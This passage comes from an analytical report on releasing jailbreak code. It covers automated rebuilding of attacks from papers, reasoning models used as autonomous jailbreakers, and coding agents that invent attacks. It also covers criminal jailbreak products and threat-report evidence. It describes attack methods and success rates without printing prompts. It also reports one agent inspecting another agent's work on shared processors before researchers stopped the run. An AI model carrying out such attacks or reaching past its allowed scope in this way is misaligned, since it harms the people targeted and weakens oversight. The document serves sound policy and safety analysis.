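| SATA-MLM | 665 | 68% | 53% | 88% | 35 points |
| GTA | 1,385 | 100% | 51% | 100% | 49 points |

Fang and colleagues report averages of 66.5% from text alone and 86.3% with the code, a gain of 19.8 points, although the five gains they list average 20.8. Two attacks account for most of the gain. The other three gained an average of 7 points, and their text-only copies already matched or beat the published rates.

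The 19.8 points are also more than an attacker would lose if the code stayed private. An attacker with the official code can run it and should get roughly the published rate, which averaged 77.0% for these attacks. The agents did better because they used the code to build improved versions. Compared with the published rate, the average loss from having only the text was about 10 points.

Even that figure is weak. The five attacks come from only four papers, and Fang and colleagues chose some of them because their copies had beaten the published rates by the most. Picking the largest gains tends to exaggerate an effect, since some of them will have been lucky runs. They report one figure per condition, with no repeats, so it is unclear how much the results would change if the program were written again. A 5-point gain on 50 requests is a difference of two or three requests.

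It is also unclear whether the text-only copies got the second chance that weak copies had in the main experiment. GTA and SATA-MLM would both have qualified for it. The second chance could help even without official code. TRIAL, one of the eight attacks built from text, started more than 10 points below its published rate and finished 2 points above it.

Official code added little to a short attack built on a fixed template, but a lot to GTA, a long program that talks to its target over several turns. Fang and colleagues found that the code mainly settled small practical choices that the papers hadn't described, such as default settings, formatting and when to retry, and rarely added a new idea. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such settings materially affect the success of several well-known families of attack, including PAIR and TAP. A long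 program has more of these settings, so its paper is more likely to leave out one that matters.

Such gaps slow readers down, but a persistent programmer can often fill them by trial and error. GTA's text-only copy still worked on about half of the requests. That is a poor result for a researcher trying to reproduce 100%, but good enough for many people who want an answer to a harmful question.

### The papers in the test

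The selection of papers favoured the system. Fang and colleagues included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and only text-model attacks that need little or no access to the model's internals, which excluded white-box attacks like GCG. They give no count of papers that the system tried and failed to turn into a program.

More importantly, many jailbreak papers print their prompts in full, often in an appendix, and the planner copies them into its specification. "Text alone" therefore usually means a paper with everything except the repository. The experiment measures what would have happened if, for example, the PAIR team had published the same appendix but kept its code private. It can't show how well the agents would work from a paper that withholds the prompts or part of the algorithm, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

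The targets were forgiving as well. Most of the comparisons used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and across all 30 copies GPT-4o gave way on an average of 74.5% of requests. A rough copy can do well against a model that resists so little. Fang and colleagues also ran every copy against newer models, where the average was much lower but the best attack still did well:

| Target | Average of the 30 attacks | Most successful attack |
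|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 82% |

TAP, for example, scored 0% on GPT-5.1. So most old attacks are nearly useless against a well-defended model, and an attacker may gain nothing by rebuilding any particular one. But easy conversion lets someone try dozens of papers instead of choosing one, and against both of these models at least one of the 30 attacks worked most of the time. Saving labour on the whole collection therefore helps an attacker more than saving it on a typical paper.

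### Attacks on image generators

In *CIPHER*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11 attacks on text-to-image models, dividing the work between agents much as Jailbreak Foundry does. These attacks are harder to rebuild in one respect, because the image generator, its safety filter and the judge all have to match the original set-up. The success rates differed from the published ones by 3.3 points on average, with a median of 1.7. The average is comparable to Jailbreak Foundry's 5.7, although the requests, targets and judges differ, and people checked the evaluation code by hand.

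Copies of attacks without official code were again less accurate in the results that Sheng and colleagues reported for the system under the name PixJail. The four copies built without official code were off by 7.9 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the seven built with it. One of the four succeeded 73.9% of the time instead of 90%, while another was off by only 0.3 points. Four attacks is a very small sample, but the results agree with Jailbreak Foundry's in that the text is usually enough to produce a working program, though the program occasionally falls well short of the reported success rate.

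These copies took about 13 minutes each on average. Nearly all the original targets were early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. None of the 11 attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-image-2.

CIPHER also stores working code and reuses it for later papers. Sheng and colleagues set aside one attack to test this, and the stored code raised the copy's success rate from 45.3% to 57.0%. If that holds more widely, each attack such a system rebuilds would make later ones somewhat easier to rebuild, including those whose inventors never released code.

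### The decision to release the system

Fang and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that reducing the engineering work may increase misuse by making known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. They call for "responsible deployment and release practices" but don't explain what those would be.

They then released nearly everything, and the package page for *Jailbreak Foundry* offers the software under the permissive MIT licence. The release includes the rebuilt attacks, the agents that turn papers into programs, and a tool that looks for new jailbreak papers, selects the practical ones, and implements and tests them. The page lists the intended uses as research, authorised testing and developing defences, and makes users responsible for obeying the law. It doesn't restrict who can download the software.

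In the slides for their ICML talk, Fang and colleagues write that they "do not publish operational attack recipes". That is hard to reconcile with a package that contains working versions of 30 attacks. The code for most of these was already public, so repackaging it probably added only convenience. But eight of the attacks had no official code, and publishing working programs for them removed whatever protection that had provided.

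The best argument for the release is that developers need current tests. A company with a large safety team could build such a system itself, but a small developer or an academic group would struggle to keep up with the literature. The system also probably gives attackers less of an advantage in December than it did in February 2026, because ordinary coding agents can now take on much longer programming tasks. Fang and colleagues argue that general-purpose tools for turning papers into code often fail on jailbreak research, but the models behind their results date from late 2025.

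The system relied on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so those companies could try to refuse this kind of work. Fang and colleagues tested replacing the commercial model in one role at a time with an open model, Kimi-K2.5. With the open model as planner, the success rate of the copy of GTA fell from 100% to 46%, but that of the copy of PUZZLED, a simple text-based attack, barely changed (82%, compared with 79%). Refusals by the big providers would therefore make complicated attacks harder to rebuild but have less effect on simple ones, at least until open models catch up.

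Maple and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in October 2026 when they withheld the code of the MLCommons benchmark. They took all their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. If an attack has a detailed paper, withholding its code would delay someone with Jailbreak Foundry by perhaps half an hour. But Maple and colleagues also keep secret which attacks they chose, and some of the submissions may have no paper for an agent to read. Keeping the selection secret probably gives more protection than withholding the code.

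### When withholding code still buys time

Withholding the code for a short black-box attack now causes almost no delay if the paper prints the prompts. Agents can rebuild the code in well under an hour for about the price of lunch. Withholding it now stops only people who can't install a Python package or direct a coding agent, and there are fewer of them every year.

A long, intricate program, by contrast, may take some days longer to reproduce, because the first automated copy could perform badly and somebody would have to find out why. Nobody has measured how long that takes. GTA's text-only copy is where one attempt by late-2025 agents ended, and a stronger agent or a patient person could have continued from there.

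Withholding should also work better when the missing part isn't ordinary programming. An agent can't recover a trained attacker's weights from a paper. It may be able to replace withheld prompts, but it would have to invent and test them, which is closer to research than to transcription. Giving agents the same papers with the prompts removed could measure how much delay withholding causes, but neither Fang and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues tried this.

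A delay of a few days helps only if someone uses the time. A developer already working on a defence might, but if no fix is expected soon, the delay mostly inconveniences other researchers. A team that wants to give developers a six-week head start has to withhold the paper as well as the repository for those six weeks, or at least the parts of the paper from which an agent could write the program.

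## AI agents that run or invent attacks themselves

Jailbreak Foundry's agents rebuild attacks that people have designed. Other AI agents can carry out an attack from start to finish or design a new one, and two studies of them seem to have opposite implications for releasing attack code. In one, general-purpose reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, jailbroke other models with little more than written instructions. If a capable public model can do this, releasing a specialized attack program adds less. In the other, coding agents that started with a library of published attacks did much better than agents that started with only one attack, which suggests that each release can help later automated research.

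### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B as attackers. Each attacker received a goal and general guidance, then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models without human help. Unlike PAIR's targets, which see one prompt at a time, these targets saw the whole conversation.

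The test had 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven areas: violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm, poisons and weapons. Three judge models scored every response from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers also scored 100 responses themselves, and their average scores were close to the judges'.

The headline success rate of 97% counts a request as successful if any attacker got a top-scoring response from any target at least once, which happened for 68 of the 70 requests. With four attackers and nine targets, each request was tried in 36 conversations. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of requests would succeed at least once, so the 97% rate is compatible with most conversations failing.

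The results for individual targets are more informative, although they still count the best of four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring response to 90% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71%, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet to two requests (3%). Success rates varied almost as much between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on 13%, largely because it often revealed its plan to the target.

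Two control experiments suggest that the attackers' reasoning mattered. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even the weakest target gave top-scoring responses to only 4% of them. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as an attacker with the same instructions on a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 responses got the top score. This control covers only one non-reasoning model, though, and Qwen3 235B's poor results show that reasoning alone isn't enough.

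The study is weaker evidence that special programs have become unnecessary. Hagendorff and colleagues didn't compare their attackers with PAIR, TAP or any other existing method. They also refined the attackers' instructions through extensive pretesting, and attackers told only to jailbreak the target didn't seem able to succeed. The instructions had suggested most of the persuasive tactics the attackers used. A reasoning model could thus replace most of the code in a program like PAIR, but somebody still had to write good instructions.

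That makes the instructions the sensitive part of the publication. The first preprint, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (August 2025), included both the instructions and the requests. The journal version, from February 2026, leaves out both, along with the example conversations, because of the risk of misuse. Researchers can obtain the material on reasonable request. Omitting the instructions and requests from the journal may have limited how many more people saw them, but it couldn't remove existing copies.

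### Tests on the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest small test, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attack succeeded in four, three of them in the first round. With so few conversations, the true success rate could plausibly be from 8% to 55%.

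Owiredu-Ashley used a specially trained attacker because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. In October 2026, *ATTCK-R* (2026) reported that most of the instruction-tuned models tested also refused to act as the attacker. Extensive work on the instructions helped, but not enough for a full experiment, so the researchers used only models from the Qwen-3 family. Refusals are mainly an obstacle for people who depend on commercial chatbots, because uncensored versions of open models are available to anyone who can run them.

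Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but released the trained attacker, which can generate new ones. Training it took about ten hours on one processor, so releasing its weights saves others far less work than releasing GPT-Red's would.

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is more useful for judging what a special program adds. Besides TAP, Franco tested a simple published method in which an uncensored open model rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing the target's response.

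| Target | One persuasive rewrite | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.6% | 8.8% |

TAP's search helped a lot against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but very little against Fable 5.1. This may be because Franco used a newer attacker model for the Fable 5.1 tests. If that attacker was better at persuasion, the result would fit the idea that capable models are making programs like TAP less necessary. But Fable 5.1 may instead have been easier to persuade, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

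Specialised attackers still seem to have some advantage. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes a model trained to conduct jailbreak conversations and to stop once it succeeds. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 59.6% across four targets, including GPT-6 Astra. The reported improvement on the best earlier method was 13.8%.

Better public models also don't necessarily make jailbreaking easier, because the targets improve too. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that the success rate against a given target can be predicted from the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If *a* and *t* are the two scores as fractions, the gap is

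log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − log(*t* / (1 − *t*))

An attacker that scores 80% and a target that scores 90% have a gap of 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81. If both improve equally on this scale, the gap stays the same, and so does the predicted success rate if safety training doesn't change. An attack program could keep up with improving targets if it lets the user substitute a newer attacker model, but would fall behind if its attacker model is fixed. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target because safety training varies between model families. The difference between DeepSeek-V3's 90% and Claude 4 Sonnet's 3% suggests how large the effect of safety training can be.

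### Agents that write new attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026), first released in March and updated in June, found a large benefit from published attacks. Its researchers gave coding agents 33 existing attack methods, the methods' results, and a script for scoring new ones. The agents then repeatedly proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to plan the next attempt. All of these algorithms are white-box attacks in the same broad family as GCG. The best new ones outperformed all the existing methods at jailbreaking an open safety classifier and at prompt injection against a model hardened to resist it.

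To find out how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers repeated part of the experiment with agents that received only GCG. They compared results using loss, which measures how far a model is from producing a chosen piece of text. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 with GCG alone and 0.12 with the full library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 and 1.06, respectively.

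The differences are large and go the same way for both agents. The agents' work shows that most of their progress came from combining parts of published methods from the library and adjusting the settings. New ideas were rare, but the agents still beat a standard automatic tuning program that had 100 trials on each of 25 existing methods.

How much of the benefit came from released code is less clear. The agents that had the library got implementations the *Claudini* team had prepared in a common format, with comparable scores, and they started from the strongest existing method. The benefit could have come from the code, the scores, the better starting point or the time saved. Giving an agent all 33 papers but no code would have been a better test of the code's contribution, especially now that software can turn many such papers into programs.

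The agents that started with only GCG also had internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 used it to find another published method and a small model that the method needed. GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was running on the same processors, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers then stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. So the experiment compared a well-organised library with whatever an agent could find for itself. An agent with no access to other people's work might have done even worse.

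A lower loss doesn't always mean a more successful attack. The losses in this comparison come from the same examples the agents were trying to improve on. In the safety classifier experiment, some older methods had a lower loss on the practice example than the agents' best algorithms but succeeded less often on new requests. The researchers didn't report how the library affected the success rate of real attacks.

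The comparison is also too coarse for a team deciding whether to release one more program. It shows the difference between having one method and having 33, while the team needs to know the difference between 33 and 34. That difference would usually be much smaller, because many of the methods are similar. But in one run the agent combined two published methods and based all its later versions on the result, so a few releases may account for much of the benefit, and their inventors could hardly have predicted which ones.

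### What the Claudini team released

The team released all the attacks the agents discovered, together with the evaluation code. They see limited potential for serious misuse because the new algorithms are not a dramatic advance and work only with access to the target's internals. They also argue that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that publishing helps people build defences instead of leaving an advantage to attackers who would find the weaknesses anyway.

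The need for internal access is a good reason for publishing an attack in many cases, because someone who has a model's weights can often remove its refusals entirely and doesn't need a jailbreak. It is a weaker reason when the attack targets safety classifiers, because if a company protects a product with an open classifier, attackers can download the same classifier and study it.

The team also had a defensive purpose. They think developers should test every new defence against this kind of automated research, and that claims of robustness aren't credible without such tests. Having the code makes this testing easier for small groups.

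But the stated reasons are about people using the attacks, not what later agents could do with the release. The experiment suggests that a collection of working attacks with a reliable way to score them is very useful to an agent, and the team published new attacks and the code for evaluating them. That doesn't make the release a mistake, since defenders' agents can use the same material, but the impact statement should have considered the risk.

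### Attacks that don't need the target's internals

Published attacks can also help agents that only send messages and read the answers. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converted 47 published jailbreak methods into programs that an agent could run, revise and combine. The agent improved 44 of them and more than doubled their average success rate on the models it practised on. A selection of the best new versions also beat a selection of the best originals on three other models. The study didn't test an agent with a smaller collection, so it doesn't show how much the number of methods mattered.

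An agent may not need a large library of techniques to start from. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent improved an attack program that began with nine well-known techniques, such as role-play. In the later part of a test against GPT-4.1, the program averaged 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings and 79% when it could rewrite the code freely. A full run to produce two sets of test prompts cost $116, took about 15 hours and needed no specialised processors. Most of the nine techniques had been common knowledge for years, so withholding any one repository would probably have made little difference to this agent. Gautam and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, plan to release the code and the prompts on publication.

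### Why the two studies differ

| | Hagendorff and colleagues | *Claudini* |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Messages only | Full access to the internals |
| Kind of attack | Persuasion over several turns | Optimised strings of text |
| What the agent produced | Conversations | New algorithms |
| Measure of success | A top-scoring harmful answer in at least one conversation | Loss in the library comparison; attack success in other tests |
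| What the agent started with | Written instructions | 33 working methods and their results |

The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of released code. One use is to run a program like PAIR to get a harmful answer. A capable model with good instructions can now do much of the same job, so the program saves less work, particularly on a target that is easy to persuade. The other use is as material for a research agent, which tests programs, takes them apart and combines them. This second use may become more important as the first declines, because better agents can do more with each program.

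Better agents will also find it easier to write the missing programs themselves. Released code could therefore become more or less valuable as research material, depending on whether agents improve faster at building on existing code or at working without it. None of these studies measured which of the two abilities improves faster.

AI agents that develop attacks weaken one common reason for releasing old ones, that they no longer work. Ma and colleagues' agent turned one method with an average success rate of 0.5% into a version that succeeded on 60.5% of requests against the same models. A failed attack can still contain a useful idea, so its current success rate may greatly understate what an agent could make of it. However, the paper usually describes the idea too, so withholding only the code may not hide it.

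## Which methods appear in documented misuse

No published jailbreak generator appears in the best-documented misuse cases of 2026, although PAIR has been free to download since October 2023, TAP since December 2023 and Best-of-N sampling since December 2024. If these programs were an important help to criminals, some trace of them should have turned up by now, because security companies study criminal forums and products, AI companies describe accounts they have banned, and investigators sometimes recover attackers' logs. These sources would still miss some kinds of use.

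### Trim's tutorial and product

In March 2026, someone using the name Trim joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum and posted a free tutorial on getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus. In June he returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that looks for weaknesses in websites. It combines Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-weight model with fourteen conventional scanning tools, and Trim advertised a finished report on a target in under ten minutes. Maor (2026) described both the tutorial and the product in *Cato CTRL™ Insights* for the network security company Cato Networks.

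The tutorial covered six methods. The ones Maor describes can all be done by hand, and his account mentions no program that searches for jailbreaks. Trim, who accessed Claude with a $4 key from a grey-market reseller, said he had adapted the instructions that steer Claude inside the product from a leaked set written for Claude Fable 5. So the jailbreak was apparently written by hand with some borrowed text, and nothing suggests that a generator was used.

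Nearly all of this comes from Trim's own posts, which he wrote first to build a reputation and then to attract business. He claimed one of his methods worked 90% of the time, and nobody seems to have checked this. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes him as selling the platform, but in June he was offering free access to the first fifty testers and looking for partners to help him make money. Neither account records a paying customer.

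Trim shared a prose tutorial in March. Another forum user replied in technical detail to confirm that the methods worked, so at least one reader could use the tutorial without any code.

### Kriminal's fixed prompt

Kriminal.ai is a chatbot for people who don't want to learn how to jailbreak models themselves. It advertises unrestricted answers, and paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 a month. Customers can also buy files of personal information on individuals or use a mode that writes software exploits. According to *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, an August 2026 analysis by ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, the service has no model of its own and sends customers' messages to commercial models, mainly Grok. It adds the same block of text to every request to make the model drop its safety rules.

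SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the evidence linking the service, Kriminal, to Grok as stronger than the evidence linking it to Claude. For Grok, ThreatDown's researchers found the supplier's name in the website's code, and the chatbot gave the same name when they asked what it was running on. The versions don't quite match, as the code lists Grok 3 models and the chatbot's answer was Grok 4. The only evidence for Claude, which Kriminal offers for long documents, is the code, and it doesn't show how Kriminal got access.

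Nobody has established where the added text came from. The operators may have written it themselves or copied it from something already in circulation. A generator such as PAIR or TAP could also have produced it, since both write fluent English, but the operators have little financial reason to run one. Kriminal charges about 10 cents a message and pays its suppliers for each call, so a fixed prompt that usually works is much cheaper than a new search for every question.

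The number of victims or customers is also unclear. Kriminal's website claimed more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users. Even if those figures are accurate, they average about eight messages per user, which is very light use for a tool that criminals supposedly rely on.

The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier tool, from February 2025, that also appeared to be Grok with added instructions. PAIR's code was more than a year old by then, and eighteen months later Kriminal was still selling the same design.

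### The search in threat reports

Two criminal products are a small sample. AI companies see far more misuse and describe some of it in threat reports. Two of the most detailed from 2026 are Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September). A third source, *Keep going bro, you've got this* by Cisco's threat research unit Talos, analyses logs that attackers left on computers, including the prompts they typed.

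| Source | What the investigators could see | How attackers got past safeguards | Jailbreak generators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Activity on Gemini, and break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated | Invented roles and cover stories | None |
| Anthropic | Activity on Claude | Hidden purposes, and projects split into harmless-looking parts | None in the cyber cases |
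| Talos | Attackers' own prompt logs | Mostly simple claims that the model couldn't verify | None; Talos found no sophisticated techniques |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presents case studies of scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence operations. None of the case studies' titles refers to a jailbreak tool, though their text could mention one.

An older finding from Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* also supports this. It reports that in early 2025, state-sponsored groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were largely failing to get past the safeguards of models such as Gemini. PAIR had worked on most test requests against an earlier Gemini model. A group using PAIR or something better would presumably have had more success, unless Google's safeguards had improved a great deal since those tests.

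This negative finding doesn't cover Microsoft's threat reports or Google's later ones, and attackers' methods may have changed since the spring. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

### Why criminals may not bother

The simplest explanation is that attackers rarely need a generator. Talos found that most of the attackers in its logs could talk the models into helping, usually without much effort. Much of what they wanted was security work that looks the same with or without permission, so falsely claiming to have permission was often enough.

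One attacker who knew little about programming wanted software for flooding websites with traffic. The model built it but later began refusing his requests as suspicious. He then repeatedly argued with it at length, writing the messages himself. A jailbreak generator might have helped him, but Talos describes no attempt to use one.

Generators such as PAIR also look for one harmful answer to one request, while many of the people Anthropic banned wanted weeks of help with a software project in which most steps look innocent on their own. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the work over smaller sessions. An optimised prompt for each step would have given him little further help.

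Attackers can also avoid refusals by using open-weight models. Trim's tutorial recommended several for when Claude refused, including one with its restrictions removed that would run on a rented server for $3 an hour. One attacker in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored model, which did the task. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) cites a ThreatDown count of 6,644 openly published models with labels such as "uncensored", which had been downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. Most of those downloads may be harmless, and one person can account for many, but such models are easy to find. They are less attractive when the task needs the abilities of a leading commercial model.

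### What account bans add

Published success rates apply to an attacker who can keep sending queries until the budget runs out, but an ordinary customer may lose the account before then.

How much this matters depends heavily on the attack. Suppose a provider flags one query in ten and closes an account after five flags, so an account lasts about 50 queries on average. These numbers are invented, because providers don't seem to publish theirs. Suppose also a replacement account costs $4, the price Trim paid for a key.

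| Attack | Queries | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, one request, full budget | 90 | 2 | $8 |
| Best-of-N, one request | 1,000 | 20 | $80 |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | 13,200 | about $53,000 |

On these assumptions, bans would hardly affect PAIR and would be a nuisance for somebody running Best-of-N. They would make Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which costs $330 in query fees, much more expensive, and the attacker would also have to find thousands of accounts. Bans are therefore a good explanation for why criminals don't use the attacks that need the most queries, but a poor one for why they don't use PAIR and TAP.

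The UK AI Security Institute avoided this expense because it was exempt from bans, but it isn't clear how many other research teams have an exemption. Independent researchers often work without one. AI Frontiers points out that probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not cover it. Exempt researchers' results overstate what a criminal could achieve for the same money.

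Attackers work hard to avoid bans, which suggests that bans hurt them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one China-linked group trying a public script that registers premium accounts automatically, and another using public tools to pool accounts from several AI companies. Anthropic reported that a man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to keep a fake-news operation running.

Stolen keys are a more serious weakness in enforcement because they make an attacker's traffic look like a legitimate customer's. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Sending many queries doesn't always lead to a quick ban either. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws and test exploits, though those prompts may have looked less suspicious than a jailbreak generator's.

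The criminals in these cases also used published code. They took account tools from GitHub, and several of the groups in Anthropic's report used PentAGI, a public program that automates hacking, or similar frameworks. Unwillingness to use published code therefore doesn't explain why they relied on hand-written jailbreaks. They would probably download a jailbreak generator just as readily if hand-written methods stopped working.

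### What the reports would miss

A provider can see a prompt but usually not the program that produced it. Because TAP's jailbreaks often transfer between models, an attacker could run it against an open model or another company's product, then send only the successful prompt to the real target. The provider would see one fluent message that could easily pass for human writing.

The Talos logs could miss generators for a different reason. They come from applications such as coding assistants, which save what the user types, but a generator normally contacts the model provider directly and may leave no such log. The people who left these logs where investigators could find them were also careless, and are probably less skilled than average.

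Companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. This could make a generator more likely to appear in the report, since a criminal running a well-known research attack would be notable. But a company might also leave the method out to avoid advertising it. Anthropic has separately analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and sorted them by hacking technique using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do to computer systems. Such an analysis could easily leave out how somebody got past a model's refusals.

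OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, in which case no single provider sees all of it. If an attacker searched for a jailbreak on one company's service and used it on another's, both companies might fail to recognise what had happened.

As a rough calculation, suppose one operation in five used a generator, and the company recognised and published this in a quarter of those cases. Each published case would then have a 5% chance of mentioning a generator, and twenty independent cases would contain no mention about 36% of the time. The lack of any mention in the threat reports is decent evidence that most recorded attackers don't use generators, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable minority who do.

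It is hardest to judge whether skilled groups use jailbreak generators. In 2025, Anthropic found that the operators of an espionage campaign had jailbroken Claude to use it in their attacks. A Russian espionage group in the September report had AI agents repeatedly rewrite its malware and test it against security products until none of them detected it. A jailbreak generator runs much the same loop, but it tests prompts against a target model. A group that can build such a system could easily build or adapt a generator. If it hasn't, that is probably because easier methods still work.

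That reason may not last. Anthropic's September report describes only one case of misuse involving the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse, and that case was illicit copying of a model's abilities. Trim, too, built his product on Opus and took only a leaked prompt from Fable. The better-protected models were available for only a short part of the period, so their near absence may mean little. But if attackers start to need these models, simple cover stories may no longer be enough, and a program that searches for jailbreaks would be more useful.

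The same applies to requests with no believable innocent explanation, such as those for detailed help with a chemical weapon. Most of the well-documented cases concern hacking, fraud and propaganda, so they are a poor guide to how people seeking weapons would proceed. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives. If those reports are right, members are learning the methods from instructors, though that doesn't show where the instructors learned them.

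## What software security learned from publishing exploit code

Jailbreak generators appear too rarely in recorded misuse to show how publishing them affects the number of attacks. Software security has far more data on a similar choice, which is whether someone who finds a flaw in a program publishes only a description of it or also code that exploits it. Researchers have recorded which of tens of thousands of flaws attackers later used.

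The published description of a software flaw is usually an advisory, which names the affected product, rates the flaw's severity and points to a fix. Proof-of-concept code shows that an attacker could exploit the flaw. It ranges from a few lines that crash the program to a finished tool that takes over the computer. An exploit framework collects many exploits behind one interface, so a user can pick an exploit and a target without writing a program. The best-known public example is Metasploit, which the security company Rapid7 maintains. Companies use it to test their own systems, but criminals can also use it to break into them.

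Publishing descriptions of software vulnerabilities has been fairly uncontroversial for years. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a defender's blog post from 2019, treats that debate as over, provided that the people who have to fix the flaw get reasonable time first, but considers the release of exploit code still contested.

### Attacks on flaws with and without public code

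*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes a model built to predict which flaws attackers will exploit, so that companies know what to fix first. The research firm Cyentia Institute studied the timing and number of attacks in *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* and *Volume 7* (2021). Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws are urgent, paid for both volumes.

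| Study | Flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | 25,159 from 2016 to 2018 | Attackers exploited 16.5% of flaws with public code within a year, and about 2.4% of the rest |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 283 of these, with code in an exploit framework | Attackers exploited 37.1% |
| Cyentia, Volume 6 | 473 from 2019, all exploited | Attacks came 47 days earlier on average when code preceded the patch |
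| Cyentia, Volume 7 | Almost 60,000 from 2017 to 2020 | The same comparison gave 98 days |
| Cyentia, Volume 7 | The exploited flaws among these | Those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, at six times as many organisations |

The 2.4% is calculated from the other figures in the paper.

None of these comparisons shows that the code caused the attacks, because people tend to write exploits for the flaws that attackers want most. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 flaws are in popular software, and attackers exploit 30% of those but only 1% of the other 9,000. Suppose also that researchers publish code for half of the popular group and 5% of the rest, and that the code has no effect on attacks. Attackers would still exploit 16% of the flaws with published code and under 3% of those without, which is almost exactly what Jacobs and colleagues found.

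Their regression partly corrects for this by controlling for the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of references in its public record. Public code still multiplied the odds of an attack by about 4.5, and code in a framework multiplied them by another 7.4. A flaw's chance of attack would rise from 2% to about 8% with public code, and to about 40% if a framework also included the code. But the vendor is a crude guide to how attractive a flaw is, since Microsoft makes both Windows and products that few people use. The model also records only whether code existed, not when it appeared, so in some cases the attacks may have come first.

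The timing results have a different weakness, which is that the Cyentia Institute counted days from the release of the patch. When exploit code comes out before a patch, the patch is often late, so the attacks would look early even if they started just as long after the flaw became public as other attacks do. The institute says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but it tested only two: that early code speeds up patching and that it speeds up detection.

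Comparing attacks just before and after exploit code appears avoids some of these problems. The first volume of Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* reports that detected attacks increase fivefold when the code is released. A flaw's popularity can't explain a sudden increase, but publicity might, because half of all exploits appear within two weeks of the flaw's publication, when the advisory is also drawing attention.

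*Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites a contrary finding by Allodi and Massacci that code on Exploit-DB, a large public archive, is a poor indicator of real attacks. This finding can be reconciled with the other results. Cyentia's data for 2017 to 2020 records attacks on about 20% of the flaws with public code. About two-thirds of the flaws attacked had no known public code.

Publishing exploit code probably leads to more attacks, mainly because it lets more people carry them out. Nobody has isolated the size of the effect, and the raw figures of 7 or 15 times almost certainly overstate it.

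### Who gains from the code

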